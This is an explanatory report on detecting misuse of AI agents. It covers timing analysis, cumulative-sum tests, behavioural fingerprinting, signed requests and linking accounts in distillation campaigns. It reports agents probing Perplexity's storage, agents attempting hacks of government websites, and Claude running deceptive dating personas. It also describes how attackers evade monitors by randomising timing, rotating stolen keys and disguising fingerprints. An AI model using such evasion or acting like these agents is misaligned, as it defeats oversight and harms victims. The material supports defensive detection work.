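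Besides its speed, the agent's failed lookups gave it away. It guessed at the names of secret files in Perplexity's cloud storage, and the logs recorded 3,681 failed lookups in 14 hours. At about four a minute, they could easily have stayed under a rate limit, but they were suspicious because they kept failing and covered more than 3,300 different file names. Perplexity's own agent platform flagged the probing to its security team, and the company's controls blocked every attempt. The failures were recorded in Perplexity's own logs, which the AI provider could not see.

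### Regular timing on Moltbook

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the coefficient of variation to try to distinguish agents acting on their own from those with a person telling them what to post. The study covered a large population of agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026 and attracted worldwide attention when agents appeared to found a religion and declare hostility towards humanity.

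Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent on a schedule to check the site and decide whether to post. Moltbook's instructions set a minimum of four hours between checks. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at fairly even intervals, and that human intervention would make them less even. The study covers 226,938 posts over fourteen days. Li calculated each agent's coefficient from its posts only, because agents could reply to comments at any time.

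Li classed agents with a coefficient below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced and 29.9% fell in between. None of the six viral themes Li traced started with a clearly autonomous agent. The other agents, 82% of the total, had posted too little to classify. A provider would have the same problem with new accounts.

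Nobody knew which agents had a person behind them, so Li checked the classification using a security breach that took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours in early February. When the site came back, every agent's login had expired. If the measure worked, agents that people were managing by hand should have returned at a different time from those running on a schedule. They apparently did, since 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

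This result is weaker support than it looks, because Li's explanation of it contradicts another explanation in the same study. Li says that owners had to log their agents in again, so agents with attentive owners came back first. But Li also reports that the autonomous share rose from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after it, and says this happened because scheduled agents needed no reconfiguration and came back before human-operated ones. The two sets of figures could both be correct, since they cover different periods.

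An outage can also distort the coefficient. If an agent has 20 intervals of exactly four hours and one gap of 44 hours, its coefficient is about 1.4, and Li's cut-offs would class it as human-influenced unless the gap were removed first. The classification also depends on how long the agents are observed. When Li extended the study from ten days to fourteen, some agents that had seemed regular no longer did, which lowered the autonomous share by 4.7 percentage points.

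Even a reliable low score would show only that posting followed a schedule. The agents that Li classed as autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day, which is hard to reconcile with waking at most six times a day and posting at even intervals. Some may have been running on simple timers that their owners had set.

The study's evidence on bulk commenting is more convincing. Four accounts produced about a third of the comments in Li's initial data, nearly all on 5 February. When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Investigators can also use such shared timing to link accounts to one operator. After the platform intervened, the four accounts' share of comments fell from 32.1% to 0.5%.

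Li also reports that the 12-second gap disappeared and that the accounts moved to sending comments in batches, less than a second apart, before they stopped. Part of this change may come from how the gaps were measured, because the 12 seconds separated different accounts on one post, while the later figure is the gap between successive comments. Other accounts then appeared with different rhythms, including one that posted 6,705 comments, most commonly three seconds apart. A rule that flagged 12-second gaps would have missed all of this later activity, but one that flagged thousands of comments at a pace no person could keep up would have caught it.

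### Bursts on a marketplace for human labour

Moltbook's schedules made regular timing a sign of automation, but on RentAHuman.ai, a marketplace where AI agents can hire people for small jobs, the sign was bursts of activity. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected 303 job offers from the site in February 2026. They used the site's identifiers, which show how each offer arrived, to separate 99 that came through programming interfaces from 204 that came through the website.

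Of the offers from programs, 41.8% followed the previous one within a minute, compared with 16.7% of those from the website. The median gap was 240 seconds for programs and 2,021 seconds for the website. The busiest program account posted 20 offers with a median gap of 28 seconds, and another posted nine with a median gap of 43 seconds.

These figures can also be used to test a simple detector. If the marketplace had treated every gap of under a minute as a sign of a program, it would have caught 41 of the 98 gaps between program offers and wrongly flagged 34 of the 203 between website offers, giving a recall of about 42% and a precision of about 55%. The true precision may be somewhat higher, since a program that controls a web browser would count as a website user in this data. Still, a single cut-off on speed separates the two groups poorly, even though their medians differ more than eightfold.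 Looking at each account's run of offers works better. One short gap is weak evidence of a program, but the busiest account had 16 consecutive gaps of less than two minutes.

### Comparing an account with its own history

A provider that applies one cut-off for request volume to all its customers will flag the busiest ones whether or not anything is wrong. It can avoid this by comparing each account with its own past activity. This works particularly well for detecting stolen API keys, because the thief takes over an account that already has a normal pattern of use.

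The cumulative-sum test, which statisticians developed for quality control in factories, is designed to notice small changes that persist. The provider first calculates an account's average number of requests per hour and the standard deviation around it. It then expresses each new hour's count as *x*(*t*), the number of standard deviations above the average, and keeps a running total:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

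The test raises an alarm when S(t) exceeds a limit, h. Subtracting the allowance k each hour stops ordinary variation from building up. The total can never fall below zero, so low counts over a quiet weekend can't offset a rise on Monday.

Suppose the allowance k is 0.75 and the alarm threshold h is 5. If an account's traffic rises by 1.5 standard deviations and stays there, the total grows by 0.75 an hour and passes 5 in the seventh hour. A test that checked each hour separately and flagged only counts three standard deviations above normal would take about fifteen hours on average to detect the change, assuming the counts follow a normal distribution. If traffic rises by only 0.5 standard deviations, the allowance is larger than the rise, so the total has no upward drift. A chance run of busy hours could still set off an alarm, but the provider couldn't rely on it.

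Suppose an account averages 1,000 requests an hour with a standard deviation of 200. A thief who added 300 requests an hour would set off the alarm in about seven hours, while one who added 100 might go unnoticed for a long time. Two requests a second, a low estimate of GTG-1002's peak rate, would add 7,200 an hour and set off the alarm at once. A thief is also easier to detect when the owner's usage is steady. If the standard deviation were only 20, an extra 100 requests an hour would be a rise of five standard deviations and would set off the alarm in the second hour.

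A smaller allowance or a lower limit would catch smaller thefts but cause more false alarms. With the settings above, and if hourly counts were independent and normally distributed, an honest account would set off a false alarm roughly once in 9,000 hours, or about once a year. A provider monitoring a million accounts would still get around 2,600 false alarms a day. Real traffic is less regular than this assumes, because customers launch products, add staff and give their agents bigger jobs. An alarm therefore justifies reading some of the requests or asking the owner whether the traffic is theirs, but it's a poor reason to cut off a key automatically.

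Anthropic describes a case that shows both the value of such a test and its main weakness. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029, attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. The month-long campaign used only stolen API keys. The hacktivist had written a program to find keys that customers had accidentally exposed, check that they worked and rotate between them, so that the attack traffic blended in with the customers' own.

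Rotation weakens the cumulative-sum test because it splits the extra traffic across accounts. The total may be large while the rise in each account stays below the allowance. To recover the total, the provider needs a way to link the accounts. The test is also of little use when a criminal opens a new account, because that account has no history to compare against.

### Whether attackers can disguise their timing

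Attackers who know that a provider monitors tempo can try to change theirs. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, asked experts how outsiders might detect AI systems operating beyond human control. They interviewed 14 people, three of them about behavioural signals, and all three doubted that timing would be reliable.

One expert, a cybersecurity practitioner, said attackers and defenders had been through this before. Once attackers realised that perfectly even timing exposed their programs, they randomised it, and defenders then tried to recognise the randomising methods. A second expert expected a rogue AI to operate during office hours and pause overnight. The third thought an agent with no deadline might have nothing to disguise, because it could divide a large task into ordinary steps whose timing would look human anyway. Bollinger and colleagues conclude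 that timing may catch unsophisticated systems, but that detection can't rely mainly on it.

The three experts are a small sample, and they were discussing rogue AI as seen from outside, not criminals as seen in a provider's logs. A provider has more evidence, including the exact time of every request and often a long account history. But the objection is stronger for AI services than the experts suggested, because so many lawful customers run agents day and night that an attacker only needs to resemble another company's agent, not a human.

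Another interviewee, who had worked on detecting attacks, was also pessimistic about looking for unusual behaviour in general. After years of attempts, "we never really succeeded at that", the interviewee said. Hand-written descriptions of known threats had worked better. This counts against relying on tests like the cumulative sum alone, since they can flag a change without showing what caused it.

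The best reply to the experts is that disguise slows an attack down. An attack that needs 7,200 requests to a model would take an hour at two requests a second, but seven and a half eight-hour days at one request every 30 seconds. In one of the intrusions that Anthropic investigated in 2026, the attacker went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. If that had taken a week, the victim would have had much longer to notice and cancel the token. An attacker can regain speed by using more accounts, but must then obtain them and keep the provider from linking them.

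Having to slow down deters some attackers more than others. A criminal racing to use a stolen password before it expires has a lot to lose by slowing down, while a spy who expects to stay in a network for a year may not care. Researchers looking for flaws in their own copy of a product have no victim who might notice them, so a delay only means they finish later.

Many attackers also don't disguise their activity, or do it badly. The agent that attacked Perplexity began slowly, then sent tens of thousands of requests in a few minutes. Its operator rotated through more than 40 disposable email accounts and about 290 proxy addresses, but left more than 10,000 campaign files where anyone could browse them. A detector that catches only careless attackers can still catch a fair number of them, although nobody has published figures on how many careful ones it misses.

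### Automation and purpose

Request tempo doesn't reveal what a sender is trying to do, even when it is undisguised. Anthropic's 2026 review of misuse describes autonomy and harm as "separate axes". Autonomy makes an operation faster and cheaper, but a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins Anthropic describes. Looking for machine-like tempo could easily miss such cases. Li likewise accepts that irregular timing on Moltbook can't distinguish a manipulator from an owner who is testing an agent or putting on a performance.

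Individual cases in the marketplace data show the same thing. An account called "Cursor Agent", apparently a coding assistant, posted seven offers for software and design work, with a median of 84 seconds between them. Someone else used the ordinary website to offer $60 an hour for a person to impersonate them in job interviews and daily meetings.

Content was a much better guide to abuse. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules to detect content such as requests to create accounts in bulk or to continue the conversation on another service. The rules flagged 52 offers, 51 of which were abusive. That result probably overstates how well the rules would work in practice, because the researchers wrote them after labelling the same offers, and a careful criminal could reword a request. But a rule against rapid posting would have flagged the coding assistant and missed the impersonation offer.

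## Identifying agents by how they behave

Agents differ not only in tempo but also in how they open a connection, fill in a form and react when a step fails. A behavioural fingerprint combines many such measurements in the hope of identifying a sender whose timing looks ordinary.

### Building and testing a fingerprint

The usual method is to record known senders, measure how they behave and train a program to tell them apart. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, did this for six agents that browse the web. They built a website with seven pages, each with a small task, such as submitting an email address or finding a button that appears only when the mouse is over a panel. Each agent went through the site 30 times with the same instructions. Thirty people did the same tasks, and three crawlers (older programs that follow links and copy pages) visited 30 times each.

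The researchers then reduced each session to a list of numbers, called features. Nine features described timing, including the inter-request interval. About 70 described the network connection, including the encryption methods the browser offered and the headers it sent, which describe the browser and the request. Another 108 covered behaviour on the page, such as mouse movements, keystrokes and scrolling.

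Next, they trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples which features go with which sender. It combined 200 decision trees, each of which sorts sessions through a series of yes-or-no questions. To check that the classifier had not just memorised its examples, they tested it on sessions it had not seen. They held back one session from each sender, trained on the other 29, and repeated this until they had tested every session once.

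| Features used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Timing | 85.7% |
| Encryption settings | 76.7% |
| Headers | 82.0% |
| Behaviour on the page | 100% |
| All of the above | 100% |

The last two rows leave out the crawlers, which don't run the script that records behaviour on the page.

Timing worked fairly well over a whole session, but it was worst at recognising people and of little use early on. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, was about 0.3 after the first few requests, while all the features together scored more than 0.6 after three. A website that wants to stop an agent before it has copied anything would therefore have to rely mostly on the network connection.

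The perfect score is good evidence that these six agents behaved differently in 2026, but it doesn't show how accurate a detector would be in real use. The score comes from 210 sessions, and even a classifier with a true error rate of 1.4% would have about a one-in-twenty chance of getting all of them right. The test sessions were new, but they used the same websites, tasks and software versions as the training data. The pages were also designed to bring out differences between agents, and Kang and colleagues accept that accuracy may fall as agents change.

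Once a classifier works, a website or provider can measure a new session in the same way and assign it the closest label. This fails when the sender is of a kind missing from the training data, because the classifier has no label for it. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, trained a neural network to separate people from simple bots, which then classed 39.1% of AI agents as people. Detectors with a third category for agents identified every agent. Anyone who runs such a classifier has to keep collecting examples as new products appear, and should include "unknown" as a possible result.

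### Automation, product and operator

A fingerprint can help to establish whether a program is at work, which product it is, and who is running it. A website that bans all automation needs to know only whether a program is at work. A provider investigating misuse usually wants to know who is running it, which is the hardest to establish because thousands of unrelated customers may run the same product.

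The six-agent study classified agents by product. Three of them, AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern, ran on the same OpenAI model, yet the classifier separated them without error by their behaviour on the page. The differences must have come from the software around the model. Skyvern, for instance, entered text into forms without producing any keystrokes. The agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI ran on different models but had almost identical network connections. The classifier never correctly identified Google's agent from encryption settings or headers alone. It separated the three fairly well by timing, with F1 scores between 0.90 and 0.95, and perfectly by behaviour on the page.

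Some of the network features may have identified the computer hosting the agent rather than the product. The six agents fell into two groups according to the order in which they listed encryption methods, but Kang and colleagues think this probably depends on the host computer. If so, a company could change part of its agent's fingerprint by moving to a different data centre. When the researchers removed the features most likely to reflect the computer or its network, the F1 score fell from 0.74 to 0.71 for encryption settings and from 0.79 to 0.74 for headers, but remained perfect for behaviour on the page.

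Choudhary and colleagues asked how few features a detector needs. They recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled a browser through Playwright, a common tool for controlling browsers with code. They compared these sessions with recordings of people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to check that visitors are human, and with artificial data representing simpler bots.

The detector caught every agent without mistaking any person or bot for one, using only the rate of mouse movements, the variation in how long each click lasted, and a few basic browser checks. A person's hand moves the mouse continuously and holds the button for a slightly different time at each click, while Playwright produces few movements and nearly uniform clicks. The researchers had also designed four features to capture the rhythm they expected from agents, a pause while the model worked out the next step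 and then a quick burst of action, but the detector didn't need them.

The detector had therefore learned to recognise the automation interface rather than the agent's reasoning. An ordinary script that tests a company's website through Playwright would probably look much the same. The study can't confirm this, because its bots were artificial and all its agent sessions used one model and one tool. The human recordings are also a weak point. Someone solving a CAPTCHA moves the mouse almost constantly, whereas someone reading a long article may hardly touch it. The result held after the researchers removed features that plainly depended on the task, but they kept the rate of mouse movements, which may depend on it too.

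The same study shows how reporting recall alone can mislead. One feature, the straightness of the mouse's path, caught 100% of agents when used by itself, but only because it flagged every session. Since a third of the test sessions came from agents, its precision was 33%.

An AI provider can't use most of these measurements. It sees the model's instruction to click a button, but not the mouse events that the browser then records. It does see the network connection and headers, as well as evidence that websites lack, such as the list of tools and the standing instructions that a product sends with its requests. These probably identify an unmodified product more easily than mouse movements do. Providers also fingerprint traffic to recognise illicit distillation, the covert, large-scale collection of a model's outputs to train another model without permission.

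Fingerprinting can also hurt honest users. *Known By Their Actions* (2026), which examines whether a website can identify a browsing model from its actions alone, points out that someone who knows which model is browsing can design inputs to exploit its known weaknesses. A website could therefore use fingerprinting to attack harmless agents as well as to block harmful ones.

### Harmless software with the same habits

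Fingerprints can separate products only if the products behave differently. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) wanted to find agents that employees run on company computers without approval. They argue that many such agents have a "behavioural twin", a program that behaves identically but has nothing to do with AI. For example, one script might contact an AI model every five seconds and run commands in between, while its twin contacts a public catalogue of software packages and runs the same commands.

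The argument is simple to state. Let β(*a*) stand for everything a detector can observe about how program *a* behaves, and let *f* be a detector that uses nothing else. Then:

if β(a) = β(b), then f(β(a)) = f(β(b))

The detector has to flag both programs or neither. If only one is an agent, the detector makes a mistake either way, and more training data can't prevent this.

Canale and Soulis tested two behavioural rules on one Windows computer with 12 artificial agents and nine harmless workloads. The first rule flagged any script interpreter that had an encrypted internet connection open and had started a command line. The second rule flagged any program that met those two conditions, whether or not it was a script interpreter.

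| Rule | Agents flagged | Harmless workloads flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script-running programs only | 9 of 12 | 4 of 9 | 69% |
| Any program | 10 of 12 | 4 of 9 | 71% |

Both rules raised the same four false alarms. Three were triggered by twins the researchers built, and the fourth by a routine software package installation. On the rest of the computer, the second rule correctly flagged a real coding agent, but it also flagged a code editor and the program that runs the Windows desktop.

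The precision figures depend heavily on the choice of test cases. Without the three twins, they would have been about 90%. On an office computer where hundreds of harmless programs run for every agent, they could be far lower. The test was also so small that the 95% confidence interval for the first rule's precision runs from 39% to 91%. Still, the false alarms it produced are realistic, since developers routinely install packages and edit code.

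The researchers' own detector also checks which remote service a program connects to. It detected all 12 agents in most runs and flagged none of the harmless workloads. This comparison favours the detector because the researchers had corrected it after seeing its mistakes on some of the same cases. It also missed an agent that reached its model through an unlisted relay. When an agent connected only intermittently, 15 of 40 scans at random times detected it.

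An AI provider knows that its customers are talking to an AI model, but some customers with different purposes behave alike, such as a security tester and a criminal who run the same agent product against similar networks. If their requests are identical, no behavioural detector can tell them apart, because the observed behaviour, β, doesn't include whether they have permission.

Exact matches in behaviour may be rarer in practice than the argument implies. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that real agents and ordinary automation differ in finer ways that a better detector could use, such as how soon a command follows the model's reply. Testers and criminals may also behave differently later in a job, though by then the criminals have already stolen the data. A tester will probably ask for a report on the weaknesses found, while the operators of GTG-1002 had Claude sort stolen records by their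 intelligence value.

### From habits to an operator

To name an operator, investigators need to connect the behaviour to something they already know. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, did this for the research organisation Transluce. The website urlquery.net opens web addresses that people submit for safety checks and publishes the results. Agents with restricted internet access had apparently been using it to fetch pages they couldn't reach themselves.

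Transluce found about 30,000 scans between November 2025 and September 2026 that may have come from agents, and divided the evidence into higher and moderate confidence. The researchers could see which pages someone had requested, when and in what order, but not who had requested them, so they had to identify possible agents from the scans themselves.

The clearest early case is from 6 March 2026, when someone or something tried to retrieve Thai drug-enforcement statistics and switched to a more elaborate method each time one failed. Thousands of requests from mid-April onwards used the last method tried in that case. Bursts of scans in November 2025 targeted data on theme parks and the Thai government with simpler methods, but Transluce is less confident that the same agents were behind them.

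This evidence suggests that agents were at work, but it doesn't identify their operator. To do that, Cable and colleagues compared the scans with an earlier swarm of agents that OpenAI had confirmed as its own. Much of the activity on urlquery.net targeted the same data sources, and it fell sharply on the same day as the swarm's. The researchers also found three attempts to hack into public data providers. They linked two of these to OpenAI's agents, including one against an Australian government health institute, based on shared targets, tactics and timing. They did not link the third, which was against a university library in New Mexico.

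OpenAI later acknowledged that its agents had been involved in intrusions into Australian government websites, which probably overlap with the case Transluce described. Attributions of this kind are rarely confirmed so well, but the confirmation covers only a small part of the data. The figure of 30,000 is a count of possible agent scans, not of scans traced to OpenAI.

Transluce was more cautious about a similar case in Canada. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes 899 requests to the national archives for old divorce records, and 13 of these requests carried attempted attacks. The tactics and the period matched activity that Transluce had attributed to OpenAI, but it declined to attribute these requests with confidence. This seems right, because agents from two companies could easily behave similarly if they were set similar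 tasks.

The task can be easier to identify than the operator. On 17 June 2026, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website. Over 10,000 of them carried a tag beginning with "oai", and 99.6% of those used a combination of search terms that fitted one question in a public benchmark, a standard test for AI models. The tag suggests that OpenAI ran the agents, but anyone could have written it, and any developer can run a public benchmark. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* describes a case from October 2026, a series of searches through historical newspapers, in which both the model and the operator are unknown.

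An AI provider is better placed than outside researchers to identify agents by their behaviour, because it can match a suspicious sequence against its own logs and see which account sent it. But if the sequence came from another company's model, the provider's logs won't contain it.

### What a disguise costs

Financial researchers have also sorted market participants by their behaviour. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) studied trading in a popular stock-index future on 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, and on the three days before. It classified accounts by how much they traded and how their holdings changed. An account that trades heavily but keeps its holdings close to zero is acting as an intermediary between buyers and sellers, while one that buys steadily all day is building up a position. The paper labelled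 the most active intermediaries high-frequency traders.

These groups say nothing about guilt, but they give an investigator suitable peers for the kind of comparison that prosecutors used against Coscia.

The habit that identifies market makers is also different in kind from the ones that identified the web agents. A market maker keeps its holdings small because large ones would expose it to price changes, so it can't drop the habit without changing its business. The uniform clicks of a Playwright agent are a by-product of the tool, and the agent would do its task just as well without them.

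A manipulator therefore probably loses more by disguising itself than a web agent does. *Market Manipulation* (Wang and Wellman, 2020) measured this loss in a simulated market. The manipulator bought or sold, moved the price with large false orders, and then closed its position at a profit. A detector learned to distinguish it from an honest market maker. The manipulator then learned to imitate the market maker's orders, the researchers retrained the detector on the disguised orders, and the cycle repeated.

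| Trader | Caught by the existing detector | Caught after retraining | Effect on price | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised manipulator | – | 100% | 100% | 411 |
| First disguise | 0.59% | 100% | 50% | 362 |
| Second disguise | 0% | 100% | 30% | 310 |
| Third disguise | 0% | 100% | 22% | 303 |
| Same strategy without false orders | – | – | 0% | 324 |

Each disguise evaded the existing detector almost completely, but the retrained detector caught it. Meanwhile, the manipulator's effect on the price fell to 22% of the original by the third round, not far above the honest market maker's 15%.

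The loss from disguising the false orders is clearer in the manipulator's profits. Before any disguise, the strategy earned 411 with the false orders and 324 without them, so they were worth 87. After the first disguise they were worth 38, and after the second the manipulator would have earned at least as much by trading honestly.

This result has two limitations. Wang and Wellman gave the detector correctly labelled examples of every new disguise. A real regulator would first have to find some by other means, and the manipulator would go undetected until then. The manipulator was also not learning to maximise its profit, and Wang and Wellman acknowledge that a cleverer adaptation might preserve more of it.

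A spoofer deceives other traders with the same orders that the detector examines, so making those orders look honest makes them less deceptive. In an attack that uses an AI model, by contrast, much of what a fingerprint measures has no bearing on the harm. Choudhary and colleagues tried several disguises on their web agents, including replays of real people's mouse movements, and their detector still caught all 1,274 disguised sessions. But all of these agents still used Playwright, and the researchers expect that an agent that controlled the computer another way would probably escape detection. A criminal would need to do some programming to switch tools, but the break-in would work as well as before.

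Kang and colleagues did not test any disguises. They expect that imitating human behaviour on a page or changing a browser's encryption settings would take a lot of effort, while altering headers or adding delays would take moderate effort. They also argue that someone who disguises only some layers will leave contradictions between them. That argument is plausible for a website that expects human visitors, but it is less reassuring for an AI provider, because an attacker can use a popular agent product and have a genuine fingerprint.

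Attackers would find it harder to avoid the steps of the attack itself, such as exploring a network, trying passwords and copying out data. These sequences are closer to the misconduct itself, as a spoofer's orders are in market manipulation. Security testers take the same steps, so these signs, though the hardest to disguise, are among the most likely to cause false alarms.

### Asking agents to identify themselves

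Much of the guesswork in identifying agents by their behaviour would be unnecessary if agents identified themselves, much as trading algorithms are identified in the records EU exchanges keep. The simplest way is to include a label in the request, but labels are easy to get wrong or fake.

*We found a Chinese agent fleet* (Perez, Elasky and colleagues, 2026) describes a fleet of agents that used the site urlquery.net to collect data from Amap, Alibaba's Chinese map service, in late September and early October 2026. On its busiest day, the fleet generated 1,810 reports. Across the whole period, 211 reports carried the label "claude", but the programs the agents had written resembled the work of models from the Chinese companies Tencent and Zhipu. The agents' code ran on Tencent's cloud service and passed through a proxy whose name pointed to Tencent's Hunyuan models. *AI agent fleet likely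 from Chinese firm Tencent pulled data* (Downing, 2026) also notes the name's link to Hunyuan. Perez and colleagues concluded in their preliminary report that the fleet was probably Tencent's and almost certainly not Claude.

Anyone can rent space on Tencent's cloud, so the hosting alone is weak evidence. The proxy's name and the style of the code strengthen the case but don't make it conclusive. The false label may not have been deliberate, because AI models sometimes give the wrong name for themselves.

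A signed request is much harder to fake. The operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. The agent's software signs each request with the secret key, and the recipient checks the signature with the published key. An outsider without the secret key can't produce a valid signature, and so can't impersonate the agent.

Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for websites, keeps a public directory of bots. The entry for Cloudflare's own scanning tool lists the operator and the address of its published keys, and marks the bot as directly controlled by the operator. Other bots have "intermediary" access, which means that end users can control them. A signature from one of these bots identifies the product but not the person who instructed it.

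The same limit applies to AI services. An API key already ties each request to an account, and a signature from the agent's software would add reliable evidence of which product sent it, but neither would reveal the purpose of the work. Someone who copied the signing key could also sign requests as the victim, just as an attacker with a stolen API key looks like a customer.

Whether operators declare themselves honestly depends on the consequences. Companies that run many agents for ordinary work have the most to gain, if declaring them brings fewer false alarms or higher limits. Firms that sell agent products also have a reason to sign requests, because signatures stop others from using their name. A customer whose agent does something harmful by mistake would probably have declared it truthfully, which would help the provider warn the right person quickly.

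If declared agents get worse treatment, operators have an incentive to hide that their software is an agent. Many websites publish a file listing pages that crawlers should avoid, and Kang and colleagues cite Cloudflare's observation that Perplexity got around these files by presenting its software as an ordinary browser. An AI provider is in a better position than those websites because it earns money from agents and has no general reason to turn them away.

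Criminals will declare whatever attracts the least attention. If a provider gives security testers more freedom, some attackers will claim to be security testers, as the operators of GTG-1002 did. The provider would need to check this claim with the company that supposedly ordered the test. A claim to be running a particular product is easier to check, because the provider can compare the requests with that product's usual fingerprint.

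A mismatch doesn't prove deceit. In the six-agent study, 93% of AutoGen's requests named different browsers in two headers, although AutoGen is a legitimate product and nobody had tried to disguise it. Customers also modify their agents, and updates can suddenly change a fingerprint. A provider that finds a mismatch has good reason to ask the customer about it, but not enough to close the account.

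## Linking many accounts to one operator

Most limits and detectors apply to one account at a time, so an operator with thousands of accounts can keep each of them looking ordinary. The best-documented examples come from illicit distillation, which means covertly collecting a model's outputs for training. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax made over 16 million requests to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax made about 13 million of these requests, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000.

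That comes to about 670 requests per account in total. Anthropic didn't say how long the campaigns lasted, so outsiders can't calculate a daily rate.

### Traffic per account

Anthropic's September 2026 review gives enough detail to calculate daily averages for four later campaigns. It attributes them to Alibaba, Moonshot, Xiaomi, and Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai.

| Campaign | Requests | Days | Accounts | Requests per account per day | Average gap |
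|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | nearly 3 million | 1 | over 3,500 | 857 | 100 seconds |
| Zhipu | 770,609 | 10 | 273 | 282 | 5 minutes |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 | over 1,500 | 13 | 1.8 hours |
| Moonshot | almost 300,000 | 10 | 5,380 | 6 | 4.3 hours |

These averages assume that traffic was spread evenly over accounts and days, which is probably not quite right. If 5% of Alibaba's accounts had carried half of its peak traffic, each of those 175 accounts would have sent about 8,600 requests a day, or one every ten seconds. A cap might have caught them, but not the other half of the traffic. Zhipu rotated through its accounts, so it probably had fewer than 273 in use at any moment, each sending requests faster than the average. Anthropic also attributed more than three million requests to Zhipu over the same ten days. If they all went through the same 273 accounts, the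 average would be about 1,100 per account per day.

Even so, none of the averages in the table would stand out. A developer who set a coding agent 25 tasks a day, each taking a few dozen requests, could match Alibaba's accounts. Moonshot's accounts made fewer requests a day than many people make while chatting with a model over lunch. A daily limit low enough to catch Moonshot's accounts would stop most agents before they finished their first task.

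Moonshot's traffic also looked human because real people had written many of the requests. Anthropic says that Moonshot took questions customers had put to its own model, Kimi, sent them to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers, while saving at least some of them for training. DeepSeek allegedly did the same with selected customers who were using coding agents, including Claude Code, so those requests could have carried the genuine fingerprint of a popular product.

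OpenAI found a campaign that was spread even more thinly. On 24 and 25 July 2026, it observed 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted one extraction pattern, according to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026). That is an average of two prompts per user per day. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation. The users may have sent other requests too, but a volume limit could not have identified them from so few extraction prompts, so OpenAI had to recognise what those prompts had in common.

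In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI suggest, among other measures, watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions with far more use than one customer would normally need. Both signs could expose accounts that a team of developers shares, or the busiest accounts in a pool like Alibaba's, but neither would help much against accounts that send six requests a day.

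Adding up the traffic of a pool makes it visible again, provided the right accounts go into the sum. Suppose *n* accounts each run *d* standard deviations above their usual volume, and the provider adds up a group of *N* accounts that includes them. If the accounts vary independently and by similar amounts, then:

rise in the total, in standard deviations = n × d ÷ √N

If request volume rises by 0.5 standard deviations in each of one operator's 100 accounts, too little for the cumulative-sum test to catch reliably in any one account, their total volume rises by 5 of its own standard deviations. If the provider adds up 10,000 accounts because it doesn't know which 100 belong together, that total rises by only 0.5 of its standard deviations. The provider therefore has to link the accounts before it can use their combined volume.

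### One account, many customers

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but proxy services get around this by relaying customers' requests through their own accounts. Anthropic therefore can't see who the customers are. One network that Anthropic described in February ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Such networks also spread their traffic across the cloud platforms that resell Claude.

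The accounts in a pool don't correspond neatly to the people using them. In one of Anthropic's cases, an account opened with a randomly generated email address exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. It was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom used it for about an hour to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. A behavioural fingerprint of that account would have mixed all the customers' habits. Anthropic connected the account to others because its operator logged in through the same proxies as an account farm that Anthropic had already banned.

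Pools are also used for more familiar kinds of autonomous misuse. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas on a network of dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, the personas sent about 2.36 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio obtained and rotated its access through Chinese resellers. No single conversation revealed the deception, because the instructions read like those of an ordinary role-playing app. The number of personas and the studio's other documents were much stronger evidence, but an investigator would have had to link the accounts to see them.

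A provider facing a proxy has to find the accounts that belong to the proxy and then work out which of the proxy's customers sent each request. Payment and network evidence is most useful for finding the accounts, while separating the customers depends more on what the requests contain.

### What gives a connection away

Anthropic noticed the DeepSeek accounts partly because their traffic was synchronised. The accounts shared patterns of use and payment methods, and their coordinated timing suggested that software was balancing a single workload across them. Similar reactions to an event can also link accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of the campaign's traffic to it within 24 hours. Many honest customers also switch on release day, so a switch is informative mainly when the accounts already have something else in common.

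Repeated prompts are often better evidence. Anthropic gives the example of an instruction to act as an expert data analyst and provide complete, transparent reasoning, which any customer might write. Variations of it became suspicious when they arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, all aimed at one narrow capability. Everyone who uses the same agent product sends the same long set of standing instructions, so a provider needs to remove that shared text before comparing prompts. Otherwise it will conclude that all of the product's customers are one operator.

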